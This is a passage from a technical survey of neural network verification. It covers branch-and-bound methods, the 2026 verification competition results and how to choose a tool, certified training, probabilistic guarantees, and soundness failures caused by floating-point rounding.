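|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained against attacks | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
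| CIFAR-10, larger network | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | not run | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | not run | 69.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

Almost all cases for the digit classifier are decided, but on the larger CIFAR-10 network, all the additions together closed only a quarter of the gap between β-CROWN and the upper limit.

### Functions other than ReLU

Splitting a ReLU at zero makes it linear on each side, but a sigmoid stays curved wherever we split it. Splitting still helps because a shorter piece of the curve fits between closer lines. Between z = 0 and z = 2, two parallel lines enclosing the sigmoid must be at least 0.041 apart vertically. If we split at z = 1, the gap can shrink to 0.007 for the left piece and 0.012 for the right.

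The same applies to products. If p and q both lie between −1 and 1, linear bounds allow pq to be anything from −1 to 1 at p = 0. After a split at p = 0, the bounds on the half with p ≥ 0 are −p ≤ pq ≤ p, so pq must be 0 at p = 0.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) presents GenBaB, which extends neuron splitting to such functions. GenBaB has to choose which neuron to split and where to split it. To estimate the benefit of a split, it updates the lines for that neuron, then uses linear bounds saved from the first pass to go back to the input without recalculating the layers in between. This makes the estimate fast enough to repeat for many candidates.

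The search is no longer guaranteed to end, because the verifier can split the same neuron repeatedly without making it linear. More splits can still tighten the bounds enough for a proof if the lowest margin is clearly above zero, but the search may never end if that margin is exactly zero, as with input splitting for y > 2.

Zhou and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN on a small vision transformer, an image network that contains softmax. Clipping raised the share of properties it proved from 59 to 61 percent and cut the average time per property from 22 seconds to 11. The remaining 39 percent were neither proved nor disproved.

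### When the search stalls

The number of open subproblems and the worst bound among them show whether a run is making progress. In a run that is about to fail, the number keeps growing while the worst bound hardly changes.

A larger version of the running example shows why. Suppose a network adds the outputs of ten copies of the small network, each with its own two inputs. The total never exceeds 20, but the first linear bound is 30, because each copy contributes 3 instead of 2. Let the unsafe set be y ≥ 20.5. We need three cases to bring one copy's bound down to 2, and we have to repeat these three cases for every combination of cases in the other copies.

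| Copies fully split | Open subproblems | Worst bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 |
| 1 | 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 243 | 25 |
| 9 | 19,683 | 21 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |

Each time the worst bound falls by 1, the number of subproblems triples. The verifier cannot discard any of them until it starts on the tenth copy, so the proof ends with 59,049 subproblems. Twenty copies would produce about 3.5 billion. Choosing neurons better doesn't help, because all the copies are alike.

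Tightening the relaxation with the inequality that bounds both neurons of a copy together gives y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2 for each copy, which proves the property without any splits. When a run stalls, trying cuts, joint bounds or a smaller input region therefore makes more sense than extending the time limit.

### The same function can be easy or hard to verify

In a stalled run, the fault may lie in how the network is written rather than in what it computes. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, show this with a program called ReluSplitter. It replaces a stable neuron with three neurons that together compute the same output, two of which are unstable. In the simplest version, it picks a number τ between the neuron's lower and upper bounds and uses the identity

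ReLU(z) = ReLU(ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z) + τ).

The first inner ReLU minus the second always equals z − τ, so the function stays the same. But z − τ can be positive or negative, so both ReLUs are unstable.

We can apply this to the small network on the box where x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −0.25 and 0.25. Both neurons are always active there, so y = 2·x1, and one linear bound gives the exact maximum of 2. Each pre-activation lies between 0.25 and 1.25, so we can choose τ = 0.75 for both. The rewritten network has four unstable neurons, and the best bound from the triangle relaxation is 2.25. If the unsafe set is y ≥ 2.1, the rewritten network needs splits because 2.25 is above that threshold, while the bound of 2 proves the original safe without any.

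Li and Nguyen started with 350 competition problems that the verifiers could solve within one or two minutes. They rewrote the whole first ReLU layer in convolutional networks, but only that layer's always-active neurons in the others, and tripled the time limit. As a control, they made versions with the same number of added neurons but no added instability. The table shows the average slowdown for some of the verifiers, where 0 means no change and 1 means the run took twice as long.

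| Problem set | Verifier | Control, mean | ReluSplitter, mean | ReluSplitter, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.42 |
| Handwritten digits | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 |
| Handwritten digits | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 |

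The control versions took about as long as the originals in most of these cases, so the slowdown comes mainly from the instability rather than the extra neurons. The medians are much lower than the means because many problems stayed easy while a few became extremely hard. On the 41 digit problems, Marabou timed out 13 times, α,β-CROWN three times, nnenum once and NeuralSAT never, although all four had solved every original.

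Giving the verifiers more time rarely helped. Li and Nguyen took 55 rewritten image problems on which α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT had timed out and reran them with a 20-minute limit. Only seven were solved, although the verifiers had solved the originals in less than two minutes.

Rewriting a network does not change the correct verdict, so such problems are also useful for testing verifiers. None of the four verifiers gave conflicting answers, but nnenum crashed on some rewritten networks. The 2026 competition included a set of ReluSplitter problems.

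Training can also make networks easier to verify. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) describes a method that encourages neurons to be stable, which leaves the verifier fewer to split.

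## Choosing a tool and knowing what size of network it can handle

The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on the network that implements it, so we can't predict from any single measure of size whether a tool will succeed. The tools' past results on similar problems are a better guide, and the annual competition publishes such results in detail.

### How the 2026 competition compares tools

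Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven in 2025. Ladner and colleagues ran the 2026 entries on rented Amazon machines of equal cost, and each team chose one of three. One machine had 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor. The other two had fewer cores and a graphics processor with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. The people who proposed a set of problems also chose its time limits, normally so that the whole set took at most six hours.

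The teams then voted on the sets, and the 24 that at least half of them wanted make up the main track, with 3,373 problems. Six more sets, with 245 problems, form an extended track. The organisers rescale the points in each set to give the best tool 100, so the highest possible total in the main track is 2,400. Tools get no extra points for speed as long as they answer within the time limit.

| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Problems settled | Share of 3,373 |
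|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78% |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59% |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 53% |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 61% |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 50% |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 46% |

A tool's score can differ a lot from the share of problems it settles, because every problem set has the same weight in the score. safeNLP contains almost a third of the problems but contributes a twenty-fourth of the score. On the 45 traffic-sign problems, α,β-CROWN settled 36 and Vibecheck 22. That 14-problem difference accounts for more than half of the 65-point gap between first and second place.

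Penalties also change the ranking. NeuralSAT settled 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP problems but scored zero on the set because of 86 penalties. Without them, it would have come third. A tool can also earn points for answering "holds" without a proof. SobolBox did so 204 times, each time relying on its search.

The percentages also depend on how the proposers picked the problems. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they left out images that plain CROWN could verify. A tool that settles 80 percent of such a set would settle a larger share of ordinary test images.

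α,β-CROWN failed to settle 209 problems in the main track, and 207 of them concern networks that classify or generate images or detect objects in them. On the aircraft, database, power-grid and text problems together, it missed one. Those sets contain problems that people chose with today's tools and time limits in mind, so this does not mean that every network outside image processing is easy.

### What a minimal tool can settle

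Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, wrote SuperSimple to find out how many problems need only a standard gradient attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN. The overall figure of 46 percent is flattering, because 823 of its 1,551 settled problems come from safeNLP. On the other 23 sets it settled 728 of 2,293, or 32 percent. Its results vary widely from set to set:

| Problem set | SuperSimple | Best tool | Problems |
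|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 149 | 150 | 150 |
| Small image classifiers from the CORA team | 147 | 152 | 180 |
| Sheared handwritten digits | 61 | 72 | 72 |
| safeNLP | 823 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 92 | 186 | 186 |
| ReluSplitter | 52 | 120 | 120 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 160 | 200 |

For the malware classifiers, branch and bound is almost unnecessary. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple proved nothing, as expected given how the proposers chose the images. Anyone with a new network can start with the same three steps, which require no commercial licence, and use a stronger tool for any cases they leave unresolved.

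### A competitive verifier written by a coding agent

Vibecheck came second in both tracks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software whose developers describe what they want and let a model write the code. Vibecheck reached the top score in 15 of the 24 main sets and received no penalties. nnenum, an older tool from the same university, settled fewer than half as many problems, though it entered only half of the sets and ran without a graphics processor.

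This suggests that building a strong verifier no longer takes years of programming. It is weaker evidence that an agent can invent new verification methods, because most of Vibecheck's parts follow published work. Its developers describe only its solver for branch and bound on graphics processors as "maybe new". The field also suits coding agents unusually well, because past competitions have left thousands of problems, with other tools' answers, that an agent can use to test each change to its code immediately. A user whose network is very different from the ones in those problems has less reason to rely on the competition result.

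### Why the number of parameters misleads

People often describe a verifier's reach by the largest network it has handled, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. The competition shows why this is a poor measure:

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
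| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

The image classifier VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition by this measure, but some of its 18 properties let only one pixel change. The first layer applies 64 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels, at every position of a 224-by-224 image, so it has about 3.2 million neurons. A change to one pixel reaches at most 9 × 64 = 576 of them, and the others keep a constant value. The change spreads in later layers, but most neurons still stay on one side of zero.

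The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but their properties allow every pixel value to change by up to 1/255, and they contain products and softmax, which are hard to bound tightly with linear functions. The lattice networks are large because of weight matrices that are mostly zeros, and they have only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input region into small boxes.

The quadrotor network is the smallest in the table, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck could prove anything about it. Its property must hold over a wide range of states, probably with very little margin, so a proof takes a very large number of splits.

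Before choosing a tool, it helps to find out how many inputs vary and by how much, which operations the network contains, and how many neurons remain unstable after one pass of bound propagation. A quick way to test a tool is to start with a tiny input region, which it should settle in seconds, and enlarge the region until it returns "unknown".

### Matching the tool to the problem

The next table gives a starting point for common cases, with the 2026 results that support it.

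| Problem | Tools to try first | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network with a few inputs | PyRAT, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck | each all 186 on ACAS Xu |
| ReLU image classifier | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck | 160 and 158 of 200 on CIFAR-100 |
| Sines, squares or sigmoids | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck | 68 and 66 of 69 on power grids |
| Property that relates several networks | α,β-CROWN, PyRAT | 50 and 40 of 50 on ACAS Xu variants |
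| Small ReLU network, no graphics processor | nnenum | 183 of 186 on ACAS Xu |

Licences can rule out some of these choices. α,β-CROWN needs a Gurobi licence only for certain problems. NNV and CORA run in MATLAB, which also needs a licence. PyRAT is closed source, but its developers offer a free academic licence for research. n2v, a new version of NNV in Python, is fully open source. The competition report's overview lists no external licence for Vibecheck, but its description of the tool lists Gurobi.

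Run times matter more to users than to competition entrants. On the first 46 ACAS Xu problems, where the property always holds, PyRAT took 1 to 3 seconds, Vibecheck 3 to 6, NeuralSAT usually 11 to 14, and NNV typically 20 to 40. These times exclude start-up, which takes 0.9 seconds for nnenum and 5.6 for α,β-CROWN. Restarting the tool for each of safeNLP's 1,080 problems would therefore add 16 minutes with nnenum and 1.7 hours with α,β-CROWN.

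A newcomer may also be unable to reproduce the published results, because the teams supply their own settings and strong verifiers have many settings. NeuralSAT doesn't need tuning, so an inexperienced user can probably get closer to its published performance than to α,β-CROWN's.

If the first tool returns "unknown", a second may still succeed. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a thesis chapter, found that the leading verifiers strongly complemented each other. In the 2022 competition, for instance, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other could not. By 2026 the tools were less evenly matched, and others settled more problems than α,β-CROWN in only two of the 24 main sets, by a single problem in one of them.

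### Training a network so that a verifier can prove it

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by using the verifier's bounds during training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on each example. The simplest form of certified training uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's outputs over a small box around each example. It then measures the error at the worst outputs those bounds allow, and aims to make even these outputs correct by adjusting the weights.

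The small network shows how training for a tighter bound can reduce accuracy. Interval arithmetic gives the upper bound y ≤ 4, which is the sum of the absolute values of the four weights in y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). Suppose training has to bring this bound below 2.5. It could shrink all four weights to 0.6 in absolute value, which lowers the bound to 2.4 but also lowers the largest actual output from 2 to 1.2. Or it could set both weights on x2 to zero, which gives y = 2·ReLU(x1) and a bound of 2. The network then ignores x2 and outputs 0 instead of 1 at the input (0, 1). If the original outputs were right, both changes make the network less accurate.

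Newer methods soften this trade-off by mixing two errors:

total error = α·(error from interval bounds) + (1 − α)·(error from an attack)

The attack underestimates the worst case, and the interval bounds overestimate it. A small α keeps more accuracy, but the trained network then needs a stronger verifier than interval arithmetic.

Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, a method of this kind, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no change up to ε alters the class. The last column adds the images that timed out, which gives the highest certified accuracy a perfect verifier could find.

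| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
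| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

Good classifiers with ordinary training reach about 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Networks with certified training are therefore very roughly 10 percentage points less accurate at ε = 2/255 and nearly 40 points less accurate at 8/255, although part of the difference comes from the architecture. At the larger radius, the network misclassifies more than 40 percent of images even without an attack. For many uses, a guarantee about faint pixel noise doesn't justify that loss of accuracy.

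The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy but the higher upper limit, so it may be the more robust of the two. About 5 percent of the checks (2,994 of 60,000) timed out. Run one after another, these undecided checks alone would take almost 35 days.

The competition used 60 of these checks, including 18 chosen because α,β-CROWN had timed out on them. With about six minutes per check, α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck 33. SuperSimple settled 11, all by finding counterexamples, and neither of the other two found more counterexamples than that, so they are ahead here only because of their proofs.

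### Transformers and language models

The competition's vision transformers are far smaller than the ones people use in practice. They have two or three layers and three attention heads, the parts of a layer that decide which pieces of the input to combine. The α,β-CROWN team kept them this small because larger ones would be too hard to verify, and replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. The networks classify only about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

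The team removed the images that a CROWN-like method could verify easily and those for which an attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded. Of the 200 remaining problems, α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck proved 111. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, returned "holds" on all 200. This may be a breakthrough, but the set contains almost no known violations that would expose a false "holds", so another tool needs to confirm the result.

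Memory is another obstacle for large models. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin's *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the usual programs for bound propagation keep all the weights and coefficients on a single graphics processor. Tracing the bounds of 10,000 neurons back through a layer of the same size takes 100 million coefficients, or 0.4 gigabytes. With 100,000 neurons in each layer, it takes 40 gigabytes, more than any graphics processor in the competition has. Convolutional layers need less memory because each neuron depends on only a few others. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt two techniques from the training of large models to divide the weights and coefficients among several processors, which makes larger networks possible but does not tighten the bounds.

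For language models, researchers have mostly checked narrow claims about small or old models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Interpretability researchers often find out what an attention head does on one particular input, and the paper's method tests whether that finding holds for every input in a small neighbourhood around it. Each check on GPT-2 covers one attention head at one position in the text, in the first or second of the model's twelve layers.

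Even these checks require enough computation to show why whole models are so difficult to verify. An attention score multiplies two lists of numbers that each depend on 768 values, so a polynomial zonotope would need about 590,000 terms for a single score. The method avoids storing these terms by computing bounds directly from the formula, which takes about a second per sample. On GPT-2, it did better than both CROWN and plain interval arithmetic. CROWN did worse than interval arithmetic on GPT-2, although it had done better on small models.

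In similar work, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) passes zonotopes through language models with CORA, and *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses them to produce formal certificates of fairness. None of this comes close to proving that a current chatbot never gives a dangerous answer. Nobody has written that property as a box of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the models behind current chatbots are far larger than GPT-2.

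A more practical option is to verify a small network that works alongside the language model. The safeNLP proposal suggests using verified classifiers as filters that screen messages before a larger model sees them. Both leading tools settled each of the 1,080 safeNLP problems within 20 seconds. The filters still need work, since 662 of the properties are violated even though the classifiers were trained against attacks in those same regions.

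### Guarantees that hold with a certain probability

When a network is too large for a proof, sampling can still support a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, does this by changing the classifier. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with the original network, and returns the most common class.

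If the true share of noisy copies that get this class is at least p, and p is above one half, no change to the image with a Euclidean length below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula treats the network as a black box, so its size and architecture matter only for the time each run takes.

We can only estimate p from samples. The next table shows the largest R that we can certify with 99.9 percent confidence if every copy gets the same class.

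| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image. Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less to the radius than the one before. More noise also increases the radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

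The Euclidean length of a change matters for comparisons with the competition's properties. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 1/255, the change has length 0.22, which a vote of 81 percent covers when σ = 0.25. The same change to all 150,528 values of a VGG-16 image has length 1.52, and covering it at the same noise level would take about 12 billion copies even if the vote were unanimous.

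A smoothing certificate applies only to the vote, not to a single run of the original network without noise. The certificate can also be wrong, with a probability of at most 0.1 percent in the table. Once deployed, a smoothed network needs many runs for each answer, whereas a verified network needs one.

Conformal methods bound a network's output on random inputs with a chosen probability, without modifying the network. We draw n inputs, record the outputs, and take the largest as the limit. If the next input comes from the same distribution, its output is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 outputs, so it exceeds the limit with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). A limit with 99 percent coverage therefore needs 99 samples, and one with 99.9 percent needs 999, whatever the size of the network.

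For the small network with inputs drawn uniformly from the square, the largest of 999 outputs is typically about 1.996. With that largest output as the limit, the conformal guarantee correctly says that about one new input in a thousand will produce an output above it, averaged over repeated draws. But the network outputs 2 at (1, 0), and an attacker can choose that input every time.

The statistical methods in NNV and n2v are conformal. If one of these tools returns "holds", the user should check which mode produced the result. A conformal result can be enough for a component that fails harmlessly once in a thousand random cases, but it cannot replace a proof when a single bad input is unacceptable.

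## Checking that a "holds" verdict is right

Running the network once can confirm a counterexample but not a "holds" verdict, so we have to either trust the verifier or ask for a proof that another program can check. The verdict can be wrong because the verifier has a bug, because rounding errors made its calculations wrong, or because the deployed program does not compute exactly the function that the verifier analysed.

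### Penalties in the 2026 competition

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition received penalties in the main track. Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers together with missing or invalid counterexamples, so a penalty does not always mean that a tool wrongly answered "holds".

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, 294 on 16 other sets |
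| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three other sets |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on sheared digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

A late bug in how Agate writes out counterexamples explains most of its penalties, but the other tools' penalties are harder to explain. NeuralSAT's penalties on safeNLP may also come from faulty counterexamples. A plain gradient attack finds all 662 violations in that set, so a verifier should rarely need to attempt a proof there. NeuralSAT's eight penalties on SoundnessBench are more worrying, because that set was designed to expose false "holds" verdicts.

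The scoring can also miss errors, because a tool that wrongly answers "holds" gets full points if nobody finds a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues report that in 2023 Marabou answered "holds" on every problem in the vision-transformer set, and no other tool could refute those answers. They later proved unsound because of the way Marabou used an external solver. ACT's 200 unconfirmed "holds" verdicts in 2026 are on a set of the same name and design.

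### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

To expose a false "holds", we need a property that we know is violated. The violation must be hard to find, because otherwise the verifier's own attack would find it before the verifier attempted a proof. For SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks to have violations of this kind.

The networks are small classifiers with two classes. Their inputs are lists of 10, 25 or 75 numbers, drawn at random from −1 to 1 and given random classes. Each property allows every number to change by up to 0.2 or 0.5. For each network, Zhou and colleagues prepared 20 such properties and proceeded as follows:

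1. For ten of the properties, they picked a point near a corner of the input region as the planned counterexample.
2. They trained the network to misclassify these points by a small margin, because a large margin made them easier for attacks to find.
3. At the same time, they trained it to resist attacks on all 20 properties. Each round of training reused the results of up to 300 recent attacks, since the network otherwise tended to forget how to resist them.
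4. They then attacked the finished network with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with the AutoAttack collection, and kept only the counterexamples that all these attacks missed.

Of the 260 planned counterexamples, 206 passed. On two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, changing each input by less than 0.001 was on average enough to turn a counterexample into a correctly classified point. Because ten properties have no planted counterexample, developers can't assume that every property is violated. The 2025 competition's version lacked this safeguard. Kaulen and colleagues report that all its properties were violated, so a tool could have avoided mistakes by never answering "holds". In 2026, five tools each proved 14 of the set's 60 properties.

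Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per property. The table shows how many of the violated properties each verifier reported as proved. In these runs, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT split on neurons.

| Verifier | False "holds" | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh and vision transformers |
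| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | none, but it does not support the transformers |
| PyRAT | 0 | none, but it does not support the transformers |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library. Average pooling slides a window over an image and replaces the pixels in it with their average. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, so for overlapping windows it silently computed bounds for a different function. Its developers have fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in the interaction with the Gurobi solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

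Two verifiers that use the same library can agree on a wrong verdict because they share a bug. A clean result on SoundnessBench is also limited evidence, because a verifier with a bug may run out of time before it returns a wrong verdict. The benchmark reveals the bug only if the false bounds are tight enough to "prove" the property.

ACT tests more directly by running the network on sample inputs and checking whether the actual values lie within the computed bounds. If a verifier claimed that y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) never exceeds 1.5 on the usual square, the input (1, 0), where y is 2, would expose the error. The test can catch a bug before it causes a false verdict, but it misses bugs that exclude only rare values. Once someone has found a false verdict, the tool DelBugV can shrink the network while preserving the error, which makes the bug easier to locate.

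### Rounding and the order of additions

A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant decimal digits, and the computer rounds after every operation. For example, suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100 and five copies of 0.4. The exact sum is 102.

| Order | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 first | 100 + 0.4 = 100.4 rounds to 100, five times in a row | 100 |
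| 100 last | the five copies add up to 2, and 100 + 2 = 102 | 102 |

If the sum must stay above 101, the property holds for the exact function, but a program that starts with 100 violates it. Real computers behave the same way on a smaller scale. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

A verifier that ignores rounding in its own calculations can compute a wrong bound even for the network in exact arithmetic. For example, if it computes an upper bound by adding 0.4 to 100 five times and each result is rounded to the nearest whole number, it gets 100, although the true sum is 102. The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The interval is then [100, 101] after one addition and [100, 105] after five, which contains the true sum.

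PyRAT's developers say it is sound in this sense on ordinary processors. Verifiers that use an optimisation solver also depend on the solver's rounding. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) repeated an older test that targets such errors. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use optimisation in some form, gave false proofs, while β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ did not.

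### When the deployed program computes something else

Outward rounding keeps a proof about the exact function valid, but the program in use may return a different value. If the verifier adds the 100 last, none of its steps needs rounding and it obtains the interval [102, 102]. That interval is correct for the exact function, but the program that starts with 100 returns 100.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed program can give. They proved that interval arithmetic is practically sound when the program always adds in one fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the order is unknown or can vary, this guarantee does not apply. Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the program still rounds. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the most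 extreme result is NP-hard, and sorting the numbers by size does not always find it.

In practice, the order depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the program handles at once. It can also change from one run to the next, because parallel processors may finish their shares of a sum at different times.

Researchers have built networks that pass a verifier but fail when run. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three setups, on five such networks, using 100 images of handwritten digits. They counted a setup as successful if it certified none of the images. They tested each setup on one network that is sensitive to the number format and three that are sensitive to the order of additions.

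| Difference between verification and use | Setups that detected the problem |
|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit numbers | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest test | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder test | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest test | 0 of 10 |

In one such failure, a network classified 98.11 percent of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's accuracy changed by just as much when the same library on the same graphics processor processed ten images at a time instead of one. The network in the hardest test behaved normally in all eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that a verifier should detect the problem anyway, because nobody can list every order of operations that a complex system might use.

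These networks were deliberately built to cause wrong verdicts, so they do not show how often ordinary networks are affected. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates on three unaltered image classifiers. The certificates came from a formally verified program that uses exact arithmetic. Murray found false ones only for changes to the image with a Euclidean length between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary images found none.

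When an adversary controlled the weights, however, the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for handwritten digits and 370 (7.9 percent) for CIFAR-10. These counts are lower bounds because the search can miss counterexamples. Rounding is therefore a small concern for a network from a trusted source with a comfortable margin. It matters much more if the weights come from an untrusted source or the margin is tiny.

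### Adding a bound on the rounding error

Instead of following one order, we can bound the error for all of them. For a sum of n terms in any order, the rounding error is at most about

(n − 1)·u·(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding. In the three-digit example, u is 0.005, so the limit is 5 × 0.005 × 102 = 2.55, while the worse order was off by 2. For 32-bit numbers, u is only about 0.00000006, but the errors pass through many layers and the bounds on them add up.

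Murray combines bounds of this general kind with a Lipschitz constant. In exact arithmetic, a classifier's answer is robust if

m > L·ε,

where m is the smallest margin between the chosen class and any other, L is its Lipschitz constant, and ε is the radius. The rounded network has no Lipschitz constant, because its output can jump between two inputs however close they are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the exact network and requires m to exceed L·ε by enough to cover the rounding errors at every input within the radius.

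The check takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor, and Murray ran it on all 500,000 test cases of a physics dataset. The check rejected every certificate that the earlier search had refuted. The number of certified inputs fell noticeably only for CIFAR-10, where measuring in 64-bit arithmetic recovered most of the loss. ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, was more than ten times slower. With 32-bit numbers, its graphics-processor version certified almost nothing on four of five image networks because its allowance for rounding was too large.

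Murray's method is limited to a narrower range of networks. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the ones in the tests were specially trained to keep L small. The theory excludes sigmoid and tanh because computing them involves additional rounding. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the program that applies it is separate and unverified.

Another option is to change the deployed program so that it always adds in the same order. The verifier can then model that order, though the program may run more slowly. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers. Integer additions give the same result in any order unless they overflow, and the remaining rounding errors have known bounds.

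### Verifying the program's code

A more thorough approach is to verify the code that runs the network, including its number types and library functions. General software verifiers can do this in principle. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight of them on 912 C programs with known answers.

One of the programs implements SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). The exact function never falls as x rises, but the 32-bit version sometimes does. It returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. A verifier that treats the values as real numbers would prove that the function is monotonic and miss this violation.

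On average, the eight tools gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the programs and a wrong one on 3 percent, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters, and the tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. However, Manino and colleagues saw large improvements between 2023 and 2024, after they released an earlier version of the test set. For now, code verification is more useful for a single activation function or layer than for a whole network.

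### Proofs that a small program can check

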